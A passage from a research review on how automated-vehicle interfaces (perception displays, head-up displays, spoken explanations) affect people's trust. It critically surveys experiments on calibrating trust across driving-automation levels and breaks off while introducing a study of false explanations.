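# Interfaces that help people trust automated vehicles appropriately in unfamiliar and high-stakes situations

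## Trust, automation levels and the people inside the car

An automated vehicle uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving. The human-machine interface (HMI), or simply the interface, is everything that lets the people inside learn what the car is doing and give it instructions. It includes screens, speech, sounds, vibration, buttons, the steering wheel and, in some cars, a link to staff in a remote office. Designers often hope that a good interface will make people trust the car, which is sensible only where the car deserves that trust. An interface that keeps people calm while the car is failing is dangerous, and one that alarms them while the car is driving well may lead someone to grab the wheel at a bad moment.

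UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, partly to strengthen public trust in them. The rules cover people who may look away until they have to take over, and passengers who cannot drive the car. Many more people drive cars with partial automation, which they must supervise constantly. An interface that suits one of these groups can mislead another.

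### One obstruction, seen from three seats

In a hypothetical example, a car is on an urban motorway on a dark, wet evening. It slows from 90 to 30 km/h beside a long, tarpaulin-covered heap lying half in the lane. There are no cones, signs or workers.

Suppose first that the car has only driver assistance, which steers and holds the speed while a driver supervises. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international talks on vehicle standards, sets the rules for approving such systems. It makes the driver responsible throughout because the system may fail to recognise some conditions. This driver should already be looking at the heap through the windscreen, which shows it better than any screen could. But the windscreen cannot show whether the assistance is still steering, or whether the car has slowed for the heap or only for the van in front. The driver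 needs to know this at a glance and may have to steer a second later.

If the same car has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active, the person behind the wheel is a fallback user. They may be reading, where the law allows it, but must drive when the system issues a takeover request, which regulators call a transition demand. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, road construction, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck may all require one. If nobody responds, the system carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane. A person who looks up from a book does not know what the heap is or when it appeared. They need to know at once whether they must drive, and then where the danger is.

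The last case is a passenger in the back of a robotaxi, who has no driving duty and perhaps no steering wheel. The system must therefore get past the heap by itself or with remote assistance, which is advice from staff outside the vehicle. The passenger can only stay put, press a help button, or open the door onto a motorway. It would help to tell the passenger that the car has detected the heap and is slowing on purpose and, if it stops, that the safest place is inside and that someone is on the line.

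A message that suits one role can be unhelpful or dangerous in another. "Please stay seated, the car is dealing with this" is reasonable advice for a passenger but could kill a supervising driver. A takeover request is essential for the fallback user, but a passenger who cannot reach any controls would learn from it only that something is wrong.

Engineers classify these arrangements using the six levels of automation in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The supervising driver's car is at Level 2, the fallback user's at Level 3 and the robotaxi at Level 4. At Levels 3 and 4, the system drives only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. In the joint ISO/SAE text (2021), the levels are based on the role that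 the user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle each play, not on quality. A Level 4 shuttle that circles one campus at 20 km/h may be far less versatile than a good Level 2 car.

People also cannot work out their role from what the car does. When SAE International revised the levels, it clarified that a Level 3 system may perform some of the fallback automatically and that a Level 4 system may send some alerts to the people inside. A chime therefore does not prove that anyone has to drive, and a car that can stop by itself may still have a fallback user who is supposed to be ready. That person's presence should not make the stop any less safe. SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal filed with UNECE two months before the vote, set the same aim for systems with and without a fallback user, which is to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic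 rules when they leave their design domain.

The 2026 UN rules define a fallback user as someone inside the vehicle who is correctly seated and able to take over, and a passenger as any user who is neither driver nor fallback user. The glossary *Automated Driving Roles* compares these definitions with those of SAE and of national laws. Under SAE's scheme, a user has only one role at a time, but that role can change mid-trip without the person changing seats. A commuter may supervise the car through town, press a button on the motorway and become a fallback user, then drive again from the exit. Each change alters what the commuter should do when the car meets something unfamiliar, so the current role is probably the most important thing for an interface to make clear. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, noted in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving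 Systems Adopted* that proof that a vehicle can perform the driving task does not ensure that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely.

### Trust, reliance and two things that resemble them

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, call this the definition researchers use most widely. Both conditions hold beside the heap, because the people in the car don't know what it is and could be hurt.

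Reliance is what a person does, such as leaving the system in control. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the automation shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance. Other factors can intervene at each step. Someone may trust the system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but leave it running because taking over seems like too much trouble. A robotaxi passenger's behaviour is an even weaker sign of trust, because nearly everyone leaves the car in control once it pulls away, including passengers who are terrified.

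Lee and See single out workload and situation awareness among the other influences on reliance. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A fallback user might see the heap but not realise that it blocks the lane, and so not foresee the swerve. Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was.

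If the fallback user does nothing as the car nears the heap, they may trust the car to pass it, may not have noticed it, or may be too busy with a phone call to think about it. A message about the car's abilities would address the problem only in the first case. Someone who has not noticed the heap needs their attention directed to the road, and someone who is overloaded needs fewer demands. These remedies can also conflict. Labels on every object the sensors detect may improve awareness of the surroundings, but reading them takes effort when the person has the least to spare.

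### How much trust is the right amount

Lee and See begin with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Misuse is unwarranted reliance on automation, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Misuse often comes from overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and disuse from undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust"), which is trust that falls short of it. Calibrated trust matches the system's capability.

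Drivers find it harder to calibrate their trust in cars that rarely fail. UNECE warns in its driver-assistance regulation that the better such a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it to always work, and the less they supervise it over time. It therefore requires the car to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both, but acknowledges that this monitoring cannot directly detect whether the driver is thinking about something else. Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust, regardless of the technology.

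A person's trust in a car can be about right on average but wrong in the situations that matter most. Lee and See use two further terms to describe this problem. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in the car's capability. It is poor if the car's ability drops sharply and trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Someone with high functional specificity might trust a car to keep its lane but doubt that it can interpret a police officer's hand signals. Someone with high temporal specificity would trust the car less as fog came down.

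In a hypothetical example, a car can handle 98 of every 100 ordinary junctions but only 70 of every 100 temporary road layouts, such as those with cones and half-erased lines. Its driver expects it to handle 85 out of 100 in both settings. The manufacturer then adds an attractive animation of the surrounding traffic, which raises the driver's expectation to 95 out of 100 in both.

| Invented figures, per 100 encounters | Ordinary junctions | Temporary layouts |
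|---|---|---|
| The car copes with | 98 | 70 |
| The driver expects, before the animation | 85 (13 too low) | 85 (15 too high) |
| The driver expects, after the animation | 95 (3 too low) | 95 (25 too high) |

The average size of the driver's error is 14 points both before and after the change, so the animation has not improved accuracy. It has shifted the error towards the setting where the car fails fifteen times as often, which gives the driver more reason to relax where they need to keep a hand on the wheel.

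A survey about trust in the car as a whole would not show where drivers trust it too much or too little. If 95 of every 100 encounters are ordinary junctions and five are temporary layouts, the car copes with 96.6 per cent overall, and a driver who reports 95 per cent confidence looks almost perfectly calibrated. Yet the temporary layouts account for 1.5 of the 3.4 expected failures. An ideal display would raise the driver's expectation by 13 points at junctions and lower it by 15 at temporary layouts. A researcher who averaged the two ratings would see trust fall by one point and might conclude that the display had failed.

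Real people do not think in percentages, and the example counts a harmless stop and a collision equally as failures. The calculation also matters more for some occupants than for others. A supervising driver who trusts the car too much stops being the last check on it. A robotaxi passenger does not supervise the car, so trusting it too little may do them more harm than trusting it too much, by frightening them or leading them to get out when they shouldn't.

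An interface could help people distinguish the two settings by giving them evidence on which to base their trust. Lee and See sort this evidence into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Beside the heap, the interface might show that the car has often stopped for objects like this one (performance), that the radar has detected something the cameras cannot identify (process), or that the makers did not design the system for roadworks (purpose). Trust that rests on only one kind of evidence tends to be fragile. Lee and See add that people must be able to take in the information, not just have access to it.

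### What people bring with them

Two people can watch the same display in the same situation and trust the vehicle to different degrees. In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers on people working with many kinds of automated systems, and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the weather, the manoeuvre and the person's confidence in their own ability. Learned trust comes from experience and from what people have heard or read about a system.

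The robotaxi passenger's general wariness of machines is dispositional, the extra doubt that comes with rain and darkness is situational, and the trust gained from forty uneventful rides is learned. In the few seconds it has, a display can hardly change the passenger's disposition, but it can change how they interpret this slowdown.

People who are inclined to trust automation are not necessarily worse at noticing when it fails. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, but say this needs more research. One surprising result is weak evidence for that explanation, but it is a good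 reason not to design an interface around a personality test.

Walker and colleagues, several of whom have used versions of the three-layer model, now think its distinction between situational and learned trust is too unclear. Trust in a situation affects what a person learns, and researchers use the two terms interchangeably. They prefer to separate the expectations people have before using a system from the calibration that happens as they use it. This simpler division suits designers, who have to decide what to tell people before a trip and what to tell them during it.

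### Unfamiliar to whom, and how dangerous

In a routine situation, the car behaves as the person expects. An unfamiliar situation can be new to the person or new to the system, and the two cases call for nearly opposite messages.

A first-time passenger may be startled when a robotaxi creeps forward at a junction to give its sensors a better view. The system has done this thousands of times, and a short explanation or a second junction will reassure the passenger. But a robotaxi might also encounter a street market whose stalls spill into the road every Thursday, in a town where its developers never tested it. If a passenger who lives there and knows the market well has doubts about the car, those doubts may be the best information available, and reassurance would suppress them.

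Surprise is a poor guide to which kind of novelty is present. UNECE classes roadworks and fallen loads as "unplanned" events, which are unknown in advance on any given trip but very likely to happen at some point. They may surprise a fallback user, but the engineers have to provide for them. A car can also leave its operational design domain without encountering anything novel. For example, a manufacturer may know that its system cannot drive in heavy snow and program it to stop. A strange object inside the domain can be harder to handle, because the car has crossed no boundary and the system may not detect anything unusual.

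Walker and colleagues argue for measuring experience with an automated system by the number of different situations in which a person has been able to judge it, not by time or distance. By that measure, a commuter who has covered 20,000 kilometres on one stretch of motorway is still a beginner in an unfamiliar situation. Lee and See observe that trust guides reliance most when complexity and unexpected events make it impractical to understand the system fully. People therefore rely most on trust in situations where they have had the least chance to correct it.

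Whether a situation is high-stakes is a separate question from whether it is unfamiliar. A situation is high-stakes when an error could cause serious harm, which depends on speed and on who is in the way. An empty car park with unusual markings may be new to both the passenger and the system, but at walking pace a mistake would probably only scrape a bumper. Merging into traffic at 110 km/h is routine for both of them, yet a mistake there can be fatal. The stakes of encountering the heap can change within seconds, because slowing to 30 km/h makes it less dangerous to hit but makes the car more likely to be struck from behind. A designer who tied warnings to unfamiliarity alone would alarm people in the car park and leave them uninformed during the merge.

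## Displays of what the car detects and plans

Many automated cars show the people inside a moving picture of the road, with small models of nearby vehicles and a coloured line for the car's route. In some commercial robotaxis, it appears on a screen in front of the rear seats. Such a picture could show the people beside the tarpaulin-covered heap whether the car has detected the heap and how it plans to get past. Experiments give only limited support to the argument, often made by designers, that people who can see what the car detects will trust it as much as it deserves. Displays have sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it, and in one experiment trust was higher with a display even though the car was driving towards hazards it had missed.

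### From sensor data to the screen

*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) divides the software's work into three stages that a screen can show. The software combines data from cameras, radar, laser scanners, maps and satellite positioning to detect the objects around the car. It then predicts where the moving ones will go and plans the car's path accordingly. Errors carry forward through these stages, so if the software has not detected a pedestrian, it cannot predict where that pedestrian will go or plan around them.

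Boxes or coloured outlines show which objects the car has detected. A box around the heap would show the fallback user that the car had detected something there, but not that it had identified it correctly. The bigger weakness is that an undetected object produces no graphic. With a windscreen display, a person can still see the heap and notice that it has no box, but on a centre screen that shows a drawn version of the road, the heap would be missing and the lane would look clear. If designers hide detected objects to keep the picture tidy, people may think the car has missed them. Colley and colleagues expected this, so they marked every object that mattered for driving.

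Arrows and symbols show what the software expects other road users to do, but a single arrow hides the alternatives. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023), the prediction software produced six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds, and the researchers drew only the most probable one to avoid clutter. Its colour indicated how certain the forecast was, but not what else the vehicle might do.

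A line on the road ahead shows where the car will go next. It is the best preview of a swerve, but a plain line doesn't show why the car will swerve or how fast it will go. A line running straight through a heap in the road could mean that the software has not detected the heap, or that the car will stop before reaching it.

Even a simple symbol can misrepresent what the software detects. Cars with lane keeping assist usually have a dashboard symbol that shows whether the system has found the lane markings. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, checked this symbol in about 11 hours of real driving in 13 production models from three manufacturers. They compared it with the driver's steering and with the confidence of a separate camera system viewing the same road. Nobody can know for every second whether the markings were readable, so the researchers estimated this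 from how the three signals agreed and disagreed, without treating any of them as the truth.

Yang and colleagues estimate that the dashboard showed "not detected" in only 47 per cent of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect, while the separate camera system reported low confidence in 80 per cent. In half of the camera system's low-confidence episodes, the dashboard symbol never changed. When it still showed "detected" during such an episode and the driver was not in control of the steering, the car's position in its lane varied about 60 per cent more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed. These estimates assume that the three signals err independently, which would not hold if low sun dazzled both cameras at once. But the makes differed widely in how often they reported a problem, and Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that manufacturers could design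 more complete reporting.

### Where the picture appears

A dashboard symbol is familiar and quick to read, but it cannot show where a hazard is. A centre screen has room for the whole scene, including traffic behind the car. However, a supervising driver has to look away from the road to see it and then match the drawing to the real view. *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, 2017) compared this kind of drawing, a miniature world of the car's surroundings, with a cartoon chauffeur and a plain display of the car's indicators. The miniature world raised trust most, although participants disagreed strongly about whether they needed it.

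Strips of light around the cabin can point towards a hazard and are visible at the edge of a person's vision, but they cannot tell apart two pedestrians standing one behind the other. An augmented-reality head-up display avoids both this problem and the matching problem by attaching graphics to the objects themselves. Such displays are small in today's cars. The Volkswagen display that Colley and colleagues cite has a virtual screen of 217 by 88 millimetres. Because of this size limit, experimenters usually simulate a display that fills the windscreen.

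Bright graphics may also draw attention away from objects that the display doesn't mark. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for missing something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. *Visionary Co-Driver* (2025), a paper on a head-up display that highlights potential risks, cites two studies of this effect in drivers who use augmented reality.

Having a display seems to matter more than which design it uses. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021), 20 people tried four designs in virtual reality, using augmented reality, a head-up display or bands of light. All four raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display, and they hardly differed from one another, although a sample of 20 could easily miss modest differences. *Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports three online studies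 with recorded video, and found that position did matter. In one study, which displayed the time until the car would reach another object, people trusted the car more, felt safer and found objects easier to detect when this figure was fixed to the scene rather than to the screen.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of AR HUD on Enhancing the Driver's Trust*, compared displays at moments when a crash seemed imminent. Eight drivers in their twenties supervised a simulated Level 2 car as it turned at a junction without traffic lights and came into conflict with a motorcycle. Each of them completed 12 trials, which combined three displays, two levels of risk and two turns. One display was an ordinary dashboard with the speed and icons for nearby traffic. Another added warning colours to the dashboard: red when a collision was at most one second away, orange up to two seconds and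 green up to three. The head-up display placed the same colours on the road users themselves. (Green is an odd choice for a motorcycle less than three seconds from impact.)

Despite the paper's title, ratings of trust did not differ among the displays, but drivers' behaviour did. Drivers took over least often with the head-up display and most often with the ordinary dashboard, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). They kept their eyes on the road for 92 per cent of the measured time with the head-up display, 87 per cent with the ordinary dashboard and 72 per cent with the coloured dashboard warnings, which drew their gaze down. Pupils were smallest with the head-up display, which Hu and colleagues interpreted as a sign of lower workload. But pupils also shrink when a display is brighter, and a driver whose eyes are "on the road" may be looking at the display's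 graphic rather than the motorcycle.

The more serious limit is that the car always braked in time, so leaving it in control was always the right decision. Any display that discouraged takeovers would therefore appear to help. If the car had failed to detect the motorcycle, leaving it in control would have caused a crash.

### How each layer affects trust and effort

In a 2022 study, Colley and colleagues showed 216 people in the United States a video of a drive through a busy German city centre and asked them to imagine sitting in an automated car. Each person watched one of eight versions, which showed or hid detected objects, other road users' predicted movements and the car's own path in every combination. Neural networks produced the object outlines and the forecasts of whether pedestrians would cross, so viewers saw real flicker and mistakes. The researchers drew the vehicles' paths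 by hand.

People who saw predictions rated their mental workload at 12.4 out of 20, compared with 9.9 for people who did not. They found the view more cluttered and believed the car recognised fewer pedestrians. They also rated its steering lower, although every version showed the same drive. Showing the car's own path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5.

Almost no version scored better than the plain video. Colley and colleagues conclude that people had too readily trusted a technology they knew little about, and that the graphics corrected this by exposing its imperfections. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how well an automated car would have handled the drive. Unconvincing hand-drawn lines could just as easily have lowered people's trust in a car that deserved it.

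A year later, Colley and colleagues found the opposite result for the path. They showed 238 people a nearly seven-minute video, filmed in a calmer town, with paths calculated by real prediction and planning software. Showing the car's own path raised trust from 3.41 to 3.71 out of 5, and neither kind of path affected workload. The calmer streets or the better software may explain the different result, but no study has varied them separately.

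Seeing the predictions also improved the 2023 participants' opinion of the car's steering, braking and acceleration, although the software had not controlled any of them. A person had driven the whole route by hand to free computing power for recording, and the software had worked out its paths afterwards.

### Letting people's ratings choose the design

Someone who wants to combine these layers has to decide which to show, how large and how transparent. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, gave most of these decisions to an algorithm and followed 74 people in the United States online for three days. (Their paper says that the car's own path raised trust in the 2022 comparison, which is the opposite of what the 2022 paper reports.)

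The simulated windscreen display had 16 adjustable parameters. Seven switched on or off elements such as object outlines, predicted paths or cars hidden behind buildings. The other nine set sizes and transparencies. Even if each parameter had only two settings, there would be 65,536 designs. Watching the study's 33-second test drive once with each design would take about 25 days without a break.

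Bayesian optimisation is a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or effort. After a few trials, the algorithm builds a statistical model that estimates how the person would rate designs they haven't seen, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then picks the next design, choosing one with a high estimated rating or one with an estimate so uncertain that a trial would be informative. The person rates that design, the algorithm updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

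The study had several goals, including high trust and low mental workload, and one design may not be best on all of them. For example, design A might score 4.0 for trust and 5 for workload, B 4.5 and 9, and C 3.9 and 8. A is better than C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose C. B is trusted more than A but takes more mental effort, so the choice between them depends on which goal matters more. Designs like A and B, which no other design beats on every goal, make up the Pareto front.

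Participants had one of six starting points:

- no display at all
- the average of designs made by eight specialists
- a design that participants made themselves
- optimisation from random settings
- optimisation from the specialists' design
- optimisation from the participant's own design

On the first day, people who began from random settings rated 15 short drives, and the other two optimisation groups rated ten. Everyone then took a new three-minute drive and rated the result. Apart from those with no display, the researchers next assigned people at random either to keep their first-day design or to have the algorithm adjust it once a day. The people who had adjustments gave these average ratings:

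| Rating (scale) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Visual appeal (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

Averaged over the three days, people whose design changed rated its usefulness at 6.29, compared with 4.93 for people whose design stayed fixed. Satisfaction was 6.13 compared with 4.59, and visual appeal 5.97 compared with 4.83. Starting the optimisation from random settings worked best, leading to higher trust, predictability, perceived safety and satisfaction than starting from the specialists' design, and to higher perceived safety and satisfaction than starting from people's own designs. Optimisation that started from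 an existing design got close to its final result sooner, but did not reliably beat the designs people had made by hand.

People with daily adjustments reported more trust over the three days as a whole, but the gap between the two groups did not grow significantly over time for trust or predictability. Some of the gap may therefore have existed on the first day, before the groups received different treatment. The gap did grow on the other five ratings. Workload and perceived safety improved mostly between the first and second day, and Colley and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to novelty and repeated exposure. The study also had six starting points and two treatments, with an average of fewer than seven people in each combination.

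The choice of goals would remain a problem even with a larger sample. Every goal was a rating, and the researchers did not measure situation awareness, takeovers or actual safety. The algorithm counted more trust as better, regardless of what the car could do. If flickering outlines reveal that the software is performing poorly, and people rate the car lower for it, this kind of optimisation will fade the outlines or switch them off. The 2022 comparison suggests that people do rate a car lower when they can see its imperfections. A safer version could reward designs that help people spot objects the car has missed, and could prevent the algorithm from changing essential warnings. It would also have to limit how often the layout changes, since people who need information in a hurry look for it where it was last time.

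### A planned path in a working robotaxi

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who were watching screens and in no danger. But in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*, Xie, Wang and He tested a path display in a commercial driverless taxi in Guangzhou, China. They recruited 16 people, with an average age of 23, who were prone to motion sickness and had never ridden in such a car. Each took two rides of about half an hour over a 15-kilometre city route, at least three days apart. On one ride, the headrest screen showed the car's planned path and the traffic it had detected, and on the other, a cover hid this information.

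The display had no significant effect on trust or on how predictable people found the car. Trust rose over the first ride with or without the display, so experiencing an uneventful trip seems to have mattered more than seeing the display.

The researchers also hoped the display would reduce motion sickness. Passengers get sick more easily than drivers, probably because they are worse at anticipating the car's movements, and a preview of the path might help. The median score on a sickness questionnaire rose by 6.9 points after rides without the display and by 2.1 points after rides with it, but scores varied so much between people that this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.4). Passengers' minute-by-minute ratings showed no effect. Stomach symptoms rose significantly only on rides without the display, which Xie and colleagues take as a hint of a benefit, but this evidence is weak because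 the direct comparison between the two kinds of ride found no significant difference.

The display had little chance to work in this experiment. Passengers were watching documentaries for a quiz that affected their pay, and an experimenter reminded them to concentrate if they looked away. The path appeared at the edge of the screen and showed turns but not braking, which matters for motion sickness in stop-and-go traffic. With 16 participants, the study could detect only large effects. Because the cover hid both the path and the detected traffic, the study cannot separate their effects. It does show that a path display may do very little when passengers can ignore it during a smooth ride, but none of these rides included a heap in the road.

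### When the car has missed something

The hardest test for a display is a silent failure, in which the car misses a hazard or plans a path into it without warning. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a moving simulator of a Level 2 car and exposed each to six such failures. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board. A quarter of the drivers had no display. The others had an augmented-reality head-up display that showed boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, or both. During a failure, the hazard had no box and the path ran through it. The display therefore showed the software's mistake accurately, but drivers had to notice it themselves.

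Drivers who saw only boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display, on a scale that runs to 7, but their trust was not significantly different. Trust was 15.5 points higher with the path alone and 20.8 points higher with the path and boxes together. The average trust rating across all drivers was 45.7. Adding the path to the boxes reduced situation awareness, perhaps because the view became too busy.

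All four groups supervised a car that failed in the same ways, so the extra trust came from the display and not from better driving. The experiment found no direct effect of any display on whether drivers took over successfully. If showing its mistaken plans made the car easier to supervise, and so justified the extra trust, drivers with the path display should have avoided more of the hazards. Drivers with better situation awareness did succeed more often, and Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by improving it. But people rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the hazard. They had also practised with a silent failure beforehand, which made them readier to spot a missing box than a driver would be after six faultless months.

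*Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2025) warns that transparency can give people a false sense of what a system can do. The path display in this experiment seems to have done this even though it was accurate. Boxes on the real view seem safer for a driver supervising the car in unfamiliar surroundings, because they direct attention to the road and they raised awareness without raising trust.

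It is still unclear whether any of these displays calibrates trust. In their 2023 paper, Colley and colleagues point out that a proper test would have to define how capable the automation is and compare different levels of capability. The car in Hu and colleagues' experiment coped in every trial, while the car in Wang and colleagues' experiment failed in every critical event. A display that calibrated trust would have to raise trust in the first car and lower it in the second, but no experiment covered here tested the same display in both kinds of car.

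## Spoken and written explanations

A picture of the road can show that a car has detected an obstacle, but it can't easily show why the car has stopped or how long it will wait. A sentence can explain both, and if it is spoken, a passenger who is looking at a phone can still hear it. However, a false explanation can sound as convincing as a true one, and people often cannot check it.

### Four messages for one stop

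Suppose an automated car on a city street stops behind an ambulance that has stopped in its lane with its lights flashing. The car's interface could give four separate messages.

| Content | Example | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| What the car is doing | "Stopping." | Just before it brakes, or when the stop could look like a fault |
| Why | "Ambulance stopped ahead." | When people cannot see the cause or were looking elsewhere |
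| What it will do next | "Waiting until the lane is clear." | Once the car is stationary and the wait drags on |
| What the person should do | "Please stay in the car with your seat belt on." | When the person has to act, or might do something dangerous |

A message that the car is braking soon becomes redundant, because people can feel it. It matters more to a supervising driver, who needs to know whether the assistance system is braking or has left that to them. People can check the reason for braking against what they see. If the message gives an ambulance as the reason, but the vehicle is plainly a delivery van with its hazard lights on, they learn that the car has misidentified it. A forecast of when the car will move again is the hardest message to get right. The software cannot know when an ambulance crew will finish, so it is safer to give a condition than a time.

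Only the instruction has to change with the person's role, and the table's instruction is for a robotaxi passenger. If someone must act within seconds, the instruction should probably come first, and the reason can follow later. Whether to speak at all is a separate decision, and *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) found that it should depend partly on what the passenger is doing.

### Early experiments on content and timing

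Researchers first tested such messages on people who were still doing most of the driving. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) asked 64 university students to drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students steered and controlled the speed, but the car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard a "how" message, "Car is braking," another heard a "why" message, "Obstacle ahead," a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

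Students who heard both the car's action and the reason for it ran over the edge of the road least often, 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only the action, "Car is braking." But the combined message left students feeling the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated, while the reason alone left them feeling best. Students who heard a reason, with or without the action, rated the system higher on qualities such as intelligence and reliability.

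Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge and neglect even the steering, which was still their job. They also think the combined message gave drivers too much to take in at once. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment didn't measure drivers' sense of control or their workload.

The statistics are also weaker than the paper's influence might suggest. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only road-edge excursions differed, with a p-value of about 0.01. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one result that strong would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The printed averages for feelings also run in the opposite direction to the scale as the paper describes it, so the finding about feelings depends on the written account being right. Still,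 the experiment gave designers good reason not to assume that people drive best with the message they like most.

Koo and colleagues always gave the explanation before the car acted. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether that timing mattered. In a simulated Level 4 car at the University of Michigan, 32 people took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds ahead, as in "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." On a third, it explained each action within a second afterward, as in "Emergency vehicle on shoulder, changed lanes." On the fourth, it asked for permission, as in "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?", and the car did not act if the person refused.

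In a study by Du and colleagues, people rated their trust highest when the car explained its actions before taking them. They also preferred this car to one that stayed silent and one that asked permission. When the researchers averaged the drives with explanations before and after the action, trust was not significantly higher than in the silent drives. Timing could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since those that found benefits gave explanations beforehand and the one that found no gain in trust gave them afterwards.

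When people ranked the four drives by trust, asking for permission did about as well as explaining beforehand, but they rated the car that asked as less intelligent. Asking is also a poor idea when an emergency vehicle needs to pass, because the passenger could refuse and leave the car in its way.

None of the conditions significantly changed anxiety or workload. Both were low to begin with (anxiety averaged 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and workload 3.5 out of 20), so explanations had little room to reduce them. A more serious problem is that each condition had different events. The "before" drive included an oversized vehicle and a reported traffic jam, while the "after" drive included a truck that stopped abruptly, which may account for some of the difference in trust.

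Seven seconds before an action is the best-supported time to explain it, but a car can give that much notice mostly in routine driving. At 50 km/h, it covers about 97 metres in seven seconds. It can explain a planned change of route that far ahead, but not its response to a child who has just run into the road. In a sudden emergency, the explanation may have to come during or after the action.

Yuan (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Predictability in Fostering Passenger Trust in Autonomous Ride-Hailing*, applied the idea to Apollo Go, a robotaxi service in Wuhan, China. Nineteen people aged 18 to 34 tried three interfaces in a static simulator with a 15-inch screen and an iPad. Interface A was a stylised map seen from above, and B was a more realistic view from the passenger's position. C added spoken phrases to B, such as "Turning left to avoid pedestrians."

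The average ratings of mental demand, on an 11-point scale, were 3.95 for the plain map (A), 5.63 for the realistic view (B) and 3.53 for the realistic view with speech (C). Yuan concludes that the realistic view reduced mental load and that speech reduced it further. The first conclusion contradicts the ratings, since the realistic view was significantly more demanding than the map. Adding speech lowered the load (p = 0.011), but only to about the level of the plain map.

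A map with speech might have been easier still, but Yuan left out that combination because commercial services do not usually offer it. The study's claims about trust come from interviews, not a questionnaire. In the interviews, people said the spoken phrases helped them anticipate the car's next move. The scenes covered ordinary city traffic, without accidents or bad weather, so the study gives modest support for spoken reasons on a normal ride and none for emergencies.

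### When the explanation is wrong

The messages in these three experiments were meant to be accurate, but *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), a paper presented at the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, deliberately included some false ones. In the study, 232 people in the United States, with an average age of 24, watched simulated drives online. The 27 scenes ranged from reversing in a car park to avoiding an object that fell off a vehicle at night. Each person saw nine scenes three times each, with identical driving but different explanations, which were both spoken and written on the dashboard. The researchers later dropped three scenes because the car had not driven perfectly.

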